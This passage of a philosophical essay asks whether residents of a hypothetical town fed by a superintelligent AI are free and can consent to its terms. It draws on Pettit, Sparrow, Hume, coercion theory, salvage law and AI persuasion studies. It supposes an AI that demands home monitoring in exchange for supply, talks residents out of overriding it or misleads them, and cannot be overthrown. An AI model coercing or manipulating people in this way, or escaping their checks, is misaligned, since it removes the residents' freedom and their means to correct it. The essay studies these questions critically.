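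To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to run the same model many times, changing only its instructions in some runs and only its reasons to think the customers are real in others. Anthropic compared agents with different instructions in Project Deal and found that telling them to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after accounting for sellers' asking prices. But Project Deal measured how well the agents bargained, not whether they were honest or merciful towards someone in need. Even in a better experiment, people could read the model's messages and switch it off, which the residents of the town cannot do.

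## Are people free if a powerful AI treats them well?

Suppose the training works, and the town's AI treats its 10,000 residents well for as long as it runs. Each resident receives 100 units a year, says and does what she likes, and is never threatened. Whether she is free depends on what freedom is, and political philosophers have two main answers.

On the more familiar view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, a person is free as long as nobody interferes with her. By this standard, the residents are about as free as anyone has ever been. On an older view, which its defenders trace to ancient Rome, a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her at will. Philosophers call this republican freedom, or non-domination, and by this standard the residents may not be free at all.

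### The kind master

Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who has done most to revive the republican view, asks us to imagine a slave with a kind master. The master never gives an order, so the slave spends his days as he pleases. But the master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has good reason to watch his moods and keep him happy. Hamilton (2025) points out in *Digital Domination* that a master can control a slave's behaviour in this way without ever interfering. Pettit also compares freedom to a row of open doors with no doorkeeper who could shut them with little consequence to himself.

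In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. His paper *Domination and Subordination* (2026) lists the ways of interfering. An agent can remove one of a person's options, replace it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it to her, or credibly threaten to do any of these. The most important choices are what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and getting hold of material resources.

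The main difficulty is defining "arbitrary". In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary if the powerful party could choose it without reference to the interests or opinions of the people affected. He later described it as interference that those people do not control. An AI that cares about the residents might consider their interests every day and always act wisely, but its power would still be unchecked, and so arbitrary in this sense, if only its own wishes made it consider them.

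For this reason Pettit thinks goodwill can't end domination. If an employer could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but decides to let her speak, she can say what she likes only because the employer is willing.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend versions of negative liberty, reply that they can explain most of what is wrong here. A slave who has to flatter his master can't both speak his mind and keep his comforts, so he lacks an option that other people have. How much freedom he loses depends on how likely the master is to punish him. This explanation works well for human masters, because few are reliably kind. The two views differ most when the chance of interference is close to zero, as it might be with a well-built AI.

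### Sparrow's argument

Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly. Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would not be enough. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while another agent dominates them.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices at its own discretion, whether or not it ever wants to.
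4. A superintelligent AI could do this however friendly it was, because people couldn't stop it.
5. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them unfree.
6. So, if AI research carries a real risk of producing a superintelligence, people have a strong reason to halt the research that might lead to one.

Researchers who work on AI friendliness can't easily deny the fourth step. They care so much about what a superintelligence would want because they expect it to defeat any attempt to limit its power.

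Sparrow also writes that people might pander to an AI so that it will provide for them, as dogs and cats work to please us so that we will feed them. People would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how the AI would respond. They pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to the other's power, and nobody could do that with a superintelligence.

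Sparrow's call to halt research is conditional, and he says he struggles to form an opinion on how likely superintelligence is. He also accepts that people should sometimes agree to become an AI's pets, although the benefits would have to be spectacular. He therefore identifies a serious drawback, but doesn't show that it always outweighs the benefits.

### Would it be bad if God existed?

Luck's reply begins by comparing building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. Most people will accept a small risk of a crash if the best outcome is a safe arrival. But if the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would refuse to board, whatever the odds. If Sparrow is right, the best outcome of building a superintelligence is like the hijacking that everyone survives.

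*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in the AI's place. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers from these traits that God is also perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. All of Sparrow's reasons therefore apply to God too, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God doesn't exist. Some people would accept this conclusion, but anyone who would like God to exist must reject one of the premises.

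Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and that domination reduces their freedom. He rejects the premise that people should want to be free, and claims instead that they should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something could still overrule them for the right reasons.

Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity grow rich and decadent, and people decide to attack alien civilisations to protect their luxuries. In one future, the AI can never act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI prevents the attack. He thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people.

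The example raises a problem for Sparrow, because a check held only by human beings would not protect the aliens. But the example justifies only a power to stop people from attacking others, which is much narrower than a power to decide whether people eat. The comparison with God is even weaker, because people who want God to exist want a being that is good by nature, and an AI's character depends on what its training produces. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

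He also compares the AI to a parent. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents can't care for children properly without some power to dominate them, but that they should choose the least dominating arrangement they can. The town's AI would fail this test even if it were kind, because it could easily have kept the old works in repair so that the residents could live without it, as an AI that wanted them to be optimally free would have done.

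### Unable or unwilling

Sparrow's argument fails if a friendly AI lacks the power to interfere. Developers might try to build an AI that could never want to harm anyone, and it isn't obvious whether such an AI would have power over people in the relevant sense. Consider three AIs that might run the town's water supply:

- **An unwilling AI** could close the valve but doesn't want to.
- **An AI unable to want to** could close the valve if it wanted, but its design prevents it from ever wanting to.
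- **An AI unable to act** can't close the valve, because the residents control it.

An AI that could shut off people's water but doesn't want to still dominates them, as a kind master does. An AI that is unable to shut off the water doesn't dominate anyone through the water supply, whatever it wants. An AI that is incapable of wanting to shut it off is harder to classify.

Sparrow says that people would be unfree even if an AI were certain never to want to harm them, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. But he also says that an AI that *could not* act against people's interests would preserve their freedom, and that this would presumably require designing it to be incapable of wanting to. He doubts that developers could limit a superintelligence this way, or that an AI limited this way would count as an agent. Luck convincingly answers the doubt about agency by pointing out that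 most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

Still, being unable to want something doesn't always remove an agent's power over others. A master who could never bring himself to whip his slave could still sell him, and might become harsher with age. To remove its power, an AI's inability would have to last and to cover interference as well as harm. An AI incapable of harming the residents might still ban mountaineering to keep them safe.

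It also matters who could remove the limit. If the AI can rewrite its own design, it stays unable to want harm only as long as it chooses to, so it is really just unwilling to do harm. If its developers can retrain it, the residents depend on the developers' goodwill. If nobody can change it, the residents are at no one's mercy, but no one can correct a mistake either. Sparrow warns that an AI with fixed motives may also have a fixed idea of people's interests, which those people may not share.

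Pettit's 2026 paper says it is possible *for* a master to beat his slave, because he need only decide to, but merely possible *that* a stranger will one day gain power over someone. Pettit thinks only the master dominates, while the stranger is a risk to worry about in proportion to its probability. By this reasoning, an AI permanently unable to want to interfere would not dominate the residents, although its design might still fail. If the chance of failure were one in a million each year, the chance over a century would be about 0.01 percent, but at 1 percent a year it would be 63 percent.

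Some republicans distinguish less sharply between the power to interfere and the probability of interference. *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde 2024) defines unfreedom as being subject to a risk of arbitrary interference. If a small enough risk doesn't count, even an AI that was merely unwilling to interfere might leave people free, provided they had good reason to think it would never turn on them. It's hard to see how the town's residents could have such a reason, since they couldn't verify a superintelligence's goals.

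### Power that people can challenge

Another reply to Sparrow is that an AI's power wouldn't be arbitrary if the AI had to follow people's interests and they could challenge its decisions. Pettit accepts this general principle and uses it to reconcile freedom with law. A tax interferes with people, but it need not dominate them if they can effectively contest it. An AI might act like a civil service, asking the residents what they want and doing it.

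Sparrow answers that power must be "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens and lose if it fails to convince them. Citizens can ultimately enforce this by overthrowing the government. The town's AI might listen more patiently than any minister, but the residents couldn't overthrow it.

People don't need to be as clever as an agent to control it. Legislators usually know less about money than central bankers do, but they can still change a central bank's mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives this example and argues that a formal right to overrule an agent isn't enough without the practical ability to use it. It argues that the usual republican remedies of restructuring oversight, narrowing mandates and replacing officials have no clear target when domination comes from the gap in ability itself. It also says that Pettit's theory was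 not designed to explain what it would mean to contest an agent that far outperforms its challengers.

Persuasion makes this problem worse. Suppose the residents could override the AI by majority vote, but it talked them out of it every time. The vote might be working as it should if the AI gave them honest and relevant reasons. But Pettit counts misrepresentation as interference, so if the AI misled them, it would have interfered in the choice that was supposed to restrain it. The residents might be unable to tell whether they had been misled.

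The reply is therefore right in principle, since a power that people could really challenge would not dominate them. But the challenge would have to work without the AI's cooperation. (A later section examines institutions that might make this possible.)

### Is the real wrong inferiority?

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master, which in his view is inferiority. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2024) writes that people have a distinctive objection to being placed below another person in a social hierarchy, which consists of unequal power, authority or regard. According to Wilson's (2024) review of the book, also titled *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny finds such inequalities less objectionable when they are brief, limited or easy to escape.

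He also argues that non-domination is impossible to achieve. If the mere capacity to interfere makes people unfree, everyone is always unfree, because other people could always join forces against them. A state could protect people from one another, but the state, and anyone strong enough to restrain it, could then interfere with them. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls domination an unstable mixture of two concerns: social hierarchy and protection from invasion.

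Pettit replies that a group that might form is not yet an agent with power over anyone. Café customers who are all hostile to a newcomer dominate him if each knows that the others would back her up, but not if they lack that understanding. Pettit applies similar reasoning to citizens who jointly restrain a state. A constitution can let them check the government without giving them a plan for persecuting a fellow citizen, just as the rules of the road let drivers avoid collisions without giving them a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

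Pettit also objects that inferiority depends too much on attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. If her only complaint were inferiority, Pettit argues, she would have no complaint left if Torvald were entirely goodwilled and perhaps regretted his power, even though he would still have that power by law.

Neither philosopher discusses AI in these works, but their theories have different implications for an AI that isn't a person. Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors or inferiors, and adds that a hermit has no master. An AI that wasn't a person could therefore rule the town without being anyone's superior. The residents could complain of inferiority only if it gave some of them power over others, or if human beings were ruling through it. Kolodny's theory might favour such an AI over human officials, who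 stand above the people they govern.

Under Pettit's theory, an agent that isn't a person, such as a state or company, can dominate people. He defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. The town's AI easily meets this definition, whether or not it is conscious.

Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram exempt machines for another reason. They argue that algorithms have no wills and so can't dominate anyone. This is plausible for a simple program that follows fixed rules. Pettit distinguishes agents that can only follow ready-made plans from those that can devise new ones. A pump controller with no routine for cutting off a single house has no power over that house in particular. A superintelligence could devise such a routine whenever it wanted, and its ability to make new plans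 also makes it useful.

Pettit's view fits the town better. If a human owner ran the pumps, the residents would have good reason to be careful about what they said. They would still have that reason if an AI with the same control replaced him, even if they no longer had a superior. Kolodny could reply that they would then fear only invasion, and that this fear would disappear if the AI were reliable enough. Someone who thinks the residents would have nothing to complain about if the AI were perfectly reliable should probably agree with Kolodny.

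Kolodny's objection that everyone is always dominated also matters less here. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, answers it with Dorothea Gädeke's narrower definition, which counts the ability to interfere as domination only if it rests on a lasting inequality of power. The town's AI would dominate people even by this definition. And if some AIs are persons, Kolodny's own complaint might apply to them, since he exempts states mainly for being collective bodies.

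### What freedom would require in the town

To explain how citizens could avoid domination by a state, Pettit considers its power to keep people within its borders, to single some of them out, and to set the laws as it likes. Applied to the town, his theory suggests that people receiving 100 units each would be free if:

1. Any resident could leave and make a living elsewhere, and the AI couldn't stop her.
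2. The AI couldn't cut off one household while supplying others in the same position.
3. The residents could together block or reverse a change in the general terms before their stores ran out.
4. A resident who lost out from a decision would have good reason to think it was just tough luck, and not a sign that the AI was hostile or indifferent to her.
5. These protections would still work if the AI wanted to remove them or tried to talk people out of using them.

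Nothing in the town guarantees any of this. The 100 units matter because Pettit thinks people need enough resources to exercise their basic liberties, so residents living on 5 units wouldn't be free even if no provider had power over them. But raising the supply to 5,000 units would not satisfy any of the five conditions.

Restoring the old works to 20 units per person would help more. The residents could then survive without the AI, so they could refuse its demands. They would still not be entirely free, since refusing would mean losing four-fifths of what they live on, which few people could easily accept.

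### Do states and firms pass the same test?

Constitutional democracies meet these conditions only in part. They generally let citizens leave, although other countries may refuse to admit them, and almost everyone has to live under some state. Independent courts make it harder to single people out, but they didn't protect Ephram Nestor's pension. Elections and protests limit what governments can do, yet a minority that loses every vote has little reason to blame its losses on bad luck. Pettit claims only that a non-dominating state is a coherent idea, not that it is feasible. Luck notes that Pettit wrote in 1997 that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the government he described.

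Firms also have less power over people than the AI would. Employment law, unions and the option of other jobs partly protect a worker from her employer, and she is worse off where these are missing. Hamilton argues that technology companies already dominate their users, because their algorithms influence what people do and users can't hold the companies to account. His example is a man shopping online for an engagement ring who has to use a private browser so that targeted adverts don't spoil the surprise. But most people could manage without a social media account, so this power is much less serious than power over their water. An unregulated company that owned a town's only water supply would be nearly as bad as the AI, though its staff could still refuse orders.

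The AI therefore faces the same test as states and firms, and does much worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that domination comes in degrees, so a democracy's failures don't make it as dominating as the town. Sparrow's argument should therefore carry more weight with some people than with others. A citizen of a working democracy would give up a good deal of freedom by moving to the town. Someone who is hungry under a dictatorship has much less freedom to lose, and might reasonably prefer 100 units a year from a kind AI, although she could hope to outlive the dictator but not the AI.

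## Can people who depend on an AI consent to its terms?

Someone who moved to the town to escape hunger would at least have chosen to live there, and that choice could matter a great deal. A surgeon's cut would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it. Likewise, if the residents had agreed to live under the AI, its power over them might be acceptable even though it left them less free.

Agreement has this effect only if a person has a real alternative, understands what she is agreeing to, and makes a decision that is her own. Agreements with human landlords and employers often fail one of these conditions, and courts have long had ways of dealing with that. An agreement with a superintelligent provider might fail all three.

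### Threats and offers

Suppose that in its tenth year the AI proposes to keep supplying each of the town's residents with 100 units a year if they accept constant monitoring in their homes. If they refuse, the supply will stop, and they will have only the 5 units each that their old works can still produce.

Most philosophers who write about coercion think threats coerce people and offers don't. Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if she doesn't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make her better off if she does. To tell them apart, we need a baseline for judging whether she would be worse or better off. Nozick, whose 1969 essay began the modern debate, used the "normal or natural or expected course of events" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

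But "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a task. This is an offer if the baseline is an ordinary morning, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, so the slave owner is making a threat.

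*Coercive Offers* describes a more formal scheme by the philosopher Hillel Steiner. In it, $a$ is how well off the residents would be if they complied, $b$ is how well off they would be if they refused, and $n$ is how well off they would have been if the AI had proposed nothing. If monitoring bothers each resident as much as losing 10 units, $a$ is 90 and $b$ is 5, so the answer depends on $n$.

| What the AI would have done without the proposal | $n$ | Order | Kind of proposal |
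|---|---|---|---|
| Gone on supplying everyone as before | 100 | $n > a > b$ | Threat |
| Cut the supply to what people lived on before it came | 20 | $a > n > b$ | A mixture, or "throffer" |
| Stopped supplying the town | 5 | $a > b = n$ | Offer |

Only the AI knows what it would otherwise have done, and it could take advantage of this. For example, it might announce in March that it will leave in June because it needs the energy elsewhere, then offer in April to stay if the residents accept monitoring. The same demand would have been a threat in February, but it looks like an offer in April because the residents already expect to have 5 units each.

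*Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives his related objection that the expected course of events is an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. The AI could similarly claim that it was only making a poorer offer when it began to require monitoring in return for what it had supplied freely. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead, which leaves out the proposer's own contribution. This baseline is also unstable in the town, because the AI's contribution could mean only what it supplies now or everything it has done since it arrived.

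Under a moral baseline, the AI can't change what it owes people by announcing that it plans to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Wertheimer held that a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to accept. The residents clearly have no reasonable choice but to accept. But what the AI owes them is as disputed as the baseline for Nozick's proviso, where the answers ranged from 5 to 5,000 units.

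David Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers*, rejected moral baselines for a different reason. He argued that people ordinarily think coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, so we should be able to recognise it before settling who has a right to what. His test was whether the proposer is preventing the other person from doing better. Suppose an employer on an island offers a destitute woman wages that are barely enough to live on. The offer is coercive if the employer has stopped her from building a boat and leaving. By this test, the AI's proposal is coercive if the town's works fell apart because the AI withheld spare parts, but not if they fell apart because the residents stopped doing repairs, though the AI may still be exploiting them in that case.

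Other philosophers think the history doesn't matter. In an example from Joel Feinberg, a millionaire will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she has sex with him. He didn't cause the illness, but Feinberg thought the offer was coercive because she has no acceptable way to refuse. Joan McGregor holds that a stronger party coerces a weaker one if it controls whether the weaker party suffers some serious evil, the weaker party has nowhere else to go, and the stronger party takes advantage of this. McGregor's test suits the town best, because the residents are equally unable to refuse no matter how the works decayed.

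Consent can be valid even when a person has no acceptable alternative. A patient who will die without an operation can validly consent to it when the surgeon asks her to agree only to what the treatment requires. If he also demanded her house, we would think differently about her agreement. Similarly, residents who depend on an AI for water could consent to a pipe under their gardens, because the supply needs one. Their agreement to being monitored at home counts for much less, because the AI can supply water without monitoring them.

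### The sleeping passenger

The AI might claim that the residents have already consented by staying. Hume rejected the same claim about kings in *Of the Original Contract*. He thought a poor peasant who knew no foreign language and lived from day to day on small wages was not free to leave his country. To Hume, saying that this peasant consented by staying was like saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by remaining aboard, even though he would drown if he jumped off.

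Hume accepted that people can consent without saying so, but only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. His best example was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The adults who welcomed the AI in its first week were in a similar position, because they could have refused and kept their 20 units. Ten years later they are more like Hume's passenger, who was carried onto a ship asleep and can't leave without drowning. Unlike him, they chose to enter the arrangement, but they didn't notice that they were losing the ability to leave it. Children born since then are closer to the passenger because they never made that choice.

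Warm approval from the residents wouldn't show that the AI's authority rests on their consent. Hume observed that people eventually accept even a foreign conqueror's family as their lawful rulers. They then obey willingly because they think the ruler has a right to govern, so their consent can't be the source of that right. Hume considered consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought few governments had ever had it.

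### Rescue at a price

An agreement can leave both sides better off and still be unfair. Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a stronger party exploits a weaker one by taking too much of the benefit from a deal, even if the weaker party gains and agrees freely. He suggested judging the terms by what a competitive market would produce. If several AIs were competing to supply the town, none of them could make people accept cameras in return for water.

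Wertheimer also saw a difficulty with this view. If the AI may refuse to deal with the residents, it's hard to see why offering them poor terms, which they would prefer to nothing, would be worse than refusing. The difficulty disappears if the AI isn't entitled to withdraw, and it probably isn't after supplying the town for ten years while the town's own works rusted.

Courts have ruled on such bargains made at sea. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), the master of a tug refused to help a ship in danger for less than £1,000. The ship's master sensibly agreed, but an English court later cut the payment to £200. Under an international convention of 1989, a court may change or cancel a salvage contract if someone agreed to it under the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable.

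Ordinary contract law is less generous, as Sullivan (2015), in *Svitzer Salvage v Z Energy Limited and Another [2013] NZHC 2585*, shows. In 2011 the container ship *Rena* ran onto a reef off New Zealand, and the salvage company urgently needed a tanker to remove the ship's oil. Only one suitable tanker was available, and the company hired it under protest for 200,000 dollars a day, although its usual rate was probably no more than 30,000. The court rejected a claim of duress under contract law, partly because much of the pressure came from an approaching storm and because the tanker's owner had remained open to negotiation. It didn't decide whether the more generous salvage rules applied, because it worried that a hasty ruling could discourage future rescuers.

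An AI could use the same defence if a drought, rather than its own conduct, had left the residents desperate. But the worry about discouraging rescuers would be weaker in the town, where the AI has supplied everyone for free for years.

### What people can understand

A buyer and seller rarely know equally much, and the law usually lets the better informed one profit from the difference. Courts intervene when a bargain is unconscionable. The Canadian case *Nanaimo Shipyard Ltd. v. Keith* (2008) sets two requirements for this: one party must have been at a disadvantage through ignorance, need or distress, and the bargain must be substantially unfair.

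In that case a shipyard wanted to charge a boat owner $4,500 a day and could refuse to release his boat until he paid. The Advocate quotes the court's finding that the yard charged this much only because it had a "captive customer". The court could compare the fee with what other yards charged. But the AI is the town's only provider, so a judge there would have no usual price to compare with its terms.

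Courts also set aside agreements obtained through undue influence, where one person abuses another's trust. In *Lloyds Bank plc v Bundy*, an English case of 1974, a father had mortgaged his house, his only asset, to support his son's borrowing. The Court of Appeal released him because the bank manager knew he would rely on the bank for advice. Lord Denning, one of the three judges, wanted a general rule against harsh bargains between parties of unequal power. The other two based their decision on undue influence, and English law hasn't adopted his rule. The AI's greater power and knowledge would therefore not be enough to release a resident from an agreement, but her reliance on its advice might be.

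Trustees and doctors have stricter duties. A trustee who buys something from the person whose property he manages must be able to show that the price was fair and that he told her everything relevant. A British doctor must tell a patient about any risk that a reasonable person in her position would think significant. Neither rule requires the weaker party to know as much as the stronger one. A patient needn't understand pharmacology to consent to a drug, because her doctor has a legal duty to be frank with her and she can ask another doctor.

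A superintelligence could explain its terms clearly and answer every question a resident thought to ask. She might then understand the terms better than most people understand their mortgages. But she would struggle to tell whether the AI had left anything out, because any person she asked for a second opinion would know far less than it does. An AI from another developer could advise her independently, provided the two AIs hadn't agreed on what to tell her.

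### A will of one's own

A resident might understand the terms and have somewhere else to go, and still agree only because the AI had shaped what she wanted. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AIs to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them. They may use force or manipulation, but often they only have to point out consequences or show her something new. She also gets most of her view of the world from them, so she will probably believe in God if they do.

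Most parents want their child to judge for herself eventually, and she will grow up either way, but the residents would never catch up with the AI.

AI systems are already unusually persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat with an AI, and how much further the AIs moved it.

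| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

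The AIs seem to have won by supplying more information. When limited to messages as short and slow as the debaters', they did no better than the coached debaters. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

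A doctor's duty to inform is hard to apply to an AI, because an AI that explained its terms at length would also be persuading people to accept them. Their agreement would be better informed if everything it said were true, but people who can't tell true claims from false ones may feel just as well informed if some of it were false.

The effects also faded. Among participants in the policy experiments who answered again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But the town's AI could talk to everyone daily for decades, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow. Their participants were also volunteers chatting with strangers, and people may be harder to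 persuade about cameras in their own homes.

Kulveit suggests that the law might have to protect human minds from some kinds of influence, much as it partly protects children. He isn't sure this would work, and he points out that it would mean giving up the usual liberal premise that adults' preferences are their own and that they can look after their interests. If the residents need protection from the AI's arguments as a child would, it is harder to explain why their agreement should count at all.

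One reply is that societies already restrict addictive products and remain broadly liberal, so the protection could be limited to certain kinds of influence. The protection could also restrict the AI rather than the residents. A judge may not hear a case in which she has a stake, and few people think this rule treats the parties as children. A similar rule could stop the AI from campaigning for its own terms while leaving residents free to ask it questions. Residents would still lose some useful information, because the AI knows more about its terms than anyone else.

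### What could stand in for consent?

If the residents can't validly consent now, they might have done so before they became dependent. An agreement made in the first week, when they could still safely refuse, would have had real weight, but it couldn't bind people who weren't there. At 100 births a year, about 3,000 people will have been born under the agreement after 30 years. Hume raised the same objection to the idea that a contract among distant ancestors could bind their descendants. He noted that because generations overlap, a whole people can never all choose afresh at the same time.

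Terms that lapse unless the residents renew them would give each generation a say. The residents could safely vote no only if the AI's conditions ended but the supply continued, so that monitoring stopped while the water kept running. If the supply ended too, they would have to renew or die. Even with the supply secure, the AI could persuade them before every vote. A rule that kept it silent on the subject for six months beforehand might help, since most of the persuasive effect in the experiments had gone by the follow-up, but the rule would have to cover every conversation in which the AI might hint at its views.

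Collective bargaining would stop the AI from dealing with residents one at a time. In private negotiations, it could find the argument that worked best on each household and tell each one that its neighbours had already agreed. A council that negotiated for everyone could compare what the AI had told different people and publish the terms. But a union's bargaining power comes from its members' ability to strike, and the AI doesn't depend on the residents' work. A voting rule wouldn't give them that power either. Congress took the Black Hills from the Sioux without the signatures their treaty required.

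A judge could instead ask whether the terms were fair, whatever the residents had agreed to. An American judge quoted in *Dilkes v. Jansen* wrote that a price agreed in danger may limit what the rescuer can claim but hardly binds the people he rescued, because the court will award no more than a reasonable sum. Applied to the town, this rule would bind the AI to its promises but not the residents. It would also protect children, and adults whom the AI had talked into a bad bargain. But a court can work out a reasonable price for a tow more easily than for privacy. One resident might hardly notice the cameras, while another would give up half her supply to be rid of them, and a judge who ignored what they had agreed to would have little other evidence of how much each of them minded.

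## Which rights and ownership arrangements would protect people best?

If the residents can't safely bargain with the AI, they need rights and property that protect them before any bargaining starts. Most proposals for a world in which machines do the work begin with an income for everyone. The residents already have one, worth five times what they used to live on. But it doesn't guarantee that supplies will arrive next year, limit what the AI may ask for in return, or give people something to live on if the AI refused to supply them.

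### A right that other rights depend on

The American philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that anyone who believes in human rights at all must accept a right to subsistence, which includes enough food, clean water, clothing and shelter. Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, sets out his argument in four steps:

1. If everyone has a right to one thing, and nobody can enjoy it without a second thing, then everyone has a right to the second thing too.
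2. People have some rights, such as free speech and freedom from torture.
3. Nobody can enjoy any right without subsistence.
4. So everyone has a right to subsistence.

For Shue, people enjoy a right only if they have a reasonable guarantee against "standard threats", which are common and serious but preventable. A man who could easily be attacked on his way home doesn't enjoy a right to physical safety, even if he hasn't been attacked so far. By this definition the residents don't enjoy a right to subsistence, however well they eat, because nothing guarantees next year's supply.

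Shue defended the third step partly by arguing that hunger makes people too weak to use their rights. Simon Caney replied that some rights, such as equality before the law, take no strength to enjoy. Shue's other reason, which Tomalty finds stronger, is that people who lack subsistence are easy to coerce. This applies to the town even while everyone is healthy, because a resident who fears losing her water will be careful about what she says.

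Thomas Pogge gave the counterexample of a kidnapped man who is beaten and starved by his captors but still has his nationality. In *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, Yonehara answers that the man enjoys his nationality, but not as a right, which fits Shue's definition. The residents could similarly keep every legal right they have and be unable to rely on any of them.

Onora O'Neill raised the more serious objection that a right must be a claim on someone in particular. No one person can feed all the world's hungry people, so until an institution divides the work, no particular person owes food to any particular hungry person. Tomalty accepts this and concludes that Shue's argument doesn't establish a moral right that people have simply because they are human, although a modified version might justify a legal right.

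The objection is weaker in the town's case, because only the AI can feed the residents, and it has done so for ten years while their own works decayed. Tomalty notes that a worker can claim a suitable workspace from her employer but not from her neighbour, because only the employer has the right relationship to her. The residents' claim on the AI would also rest on a relationship. If an AI can't owe anyone a duty, that claim would fail, and the duty might instead belong to the people who put the AI in charge.

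Guaranteeing subsistence requires power. Woodward (2002) argues in *Shue on Basic Rights* that Shue's argument implies a duty to set up a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that the same argument supports. The town's AI is an extreme case of this problem. It can guarantee everyone's food only because it controls all of it, and that control puts every other right at risk. A right to subsistence therefore needs to come with limits on how the guarantor may use its power.

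### Treating a benefit as property

Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, proposed such limits for governments in *The New Property* (1964). He observed that more and more Americans depended on the government for pensions, licences, jobs and contracts. The law generally treated these as gifts, so officials could attach conditions to them or take them back. New York suspended the licence of a doctor, Edward Barsky, because he had gone to prison for refusing to give a congressional committee the records of a refugee charity, an offence unrelated to how he treated patients. Reich also discussed how Ephram Nestor lost his pension, and compared the reasoning behind that decision to feudal landholding.

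Reich argued that private property had given people an area of life in which they didn't have to please the majority, and that this area shrank as they came to depend on the government. He proposed giving people rights in their benefits like those an owner has in property. Officials could then withdraw a benefit only for reasons connected with its purpose and after a fair procedure, and they would sometimes have to pay compensation.

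In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court cited Reich in saying that welfare payments might be more like property than a gratuity, and required officials to hold a hearing before stopping them. But the hearing protected families only from officials who misapplied the law. Congress could still change the law, and in 1996 it replaced the main welfare programme for families with one that expressly entitles no individual to help. In Hohfeld's terms, the families had a claim to their benefits but no immunity against Congress removing that claim.

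An immunity can cause trouble when money runs short. A government that could never cut pensions might have to close hospitals in a bad year. This problem is much less likely for the town's AI, which could lose 90 percent of its output and still supply everyone's 100 units from a tenth of what remained.

The residents would also want some power to change the terms, but the AI might then persuade them to give their rights away. A rule that let them raise the guaranteed minimum but never lower it would remove most of that danger. It would also prevent sensible trades, such as accepting a smaller supply in return for the AI's help in rebuilding their works.

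### Supply without strings

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, American courts also bar a government from requiring people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it needn't offer. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled against California for refusing a tax exemption to veterans who wouldn't swear that they didn't advocate overthrowing the government. In 1963 it ruled for Adell Sherbert after South Carolina denied her unemployment pay because she wouldn't work on Saturdays, which her religion forbade.

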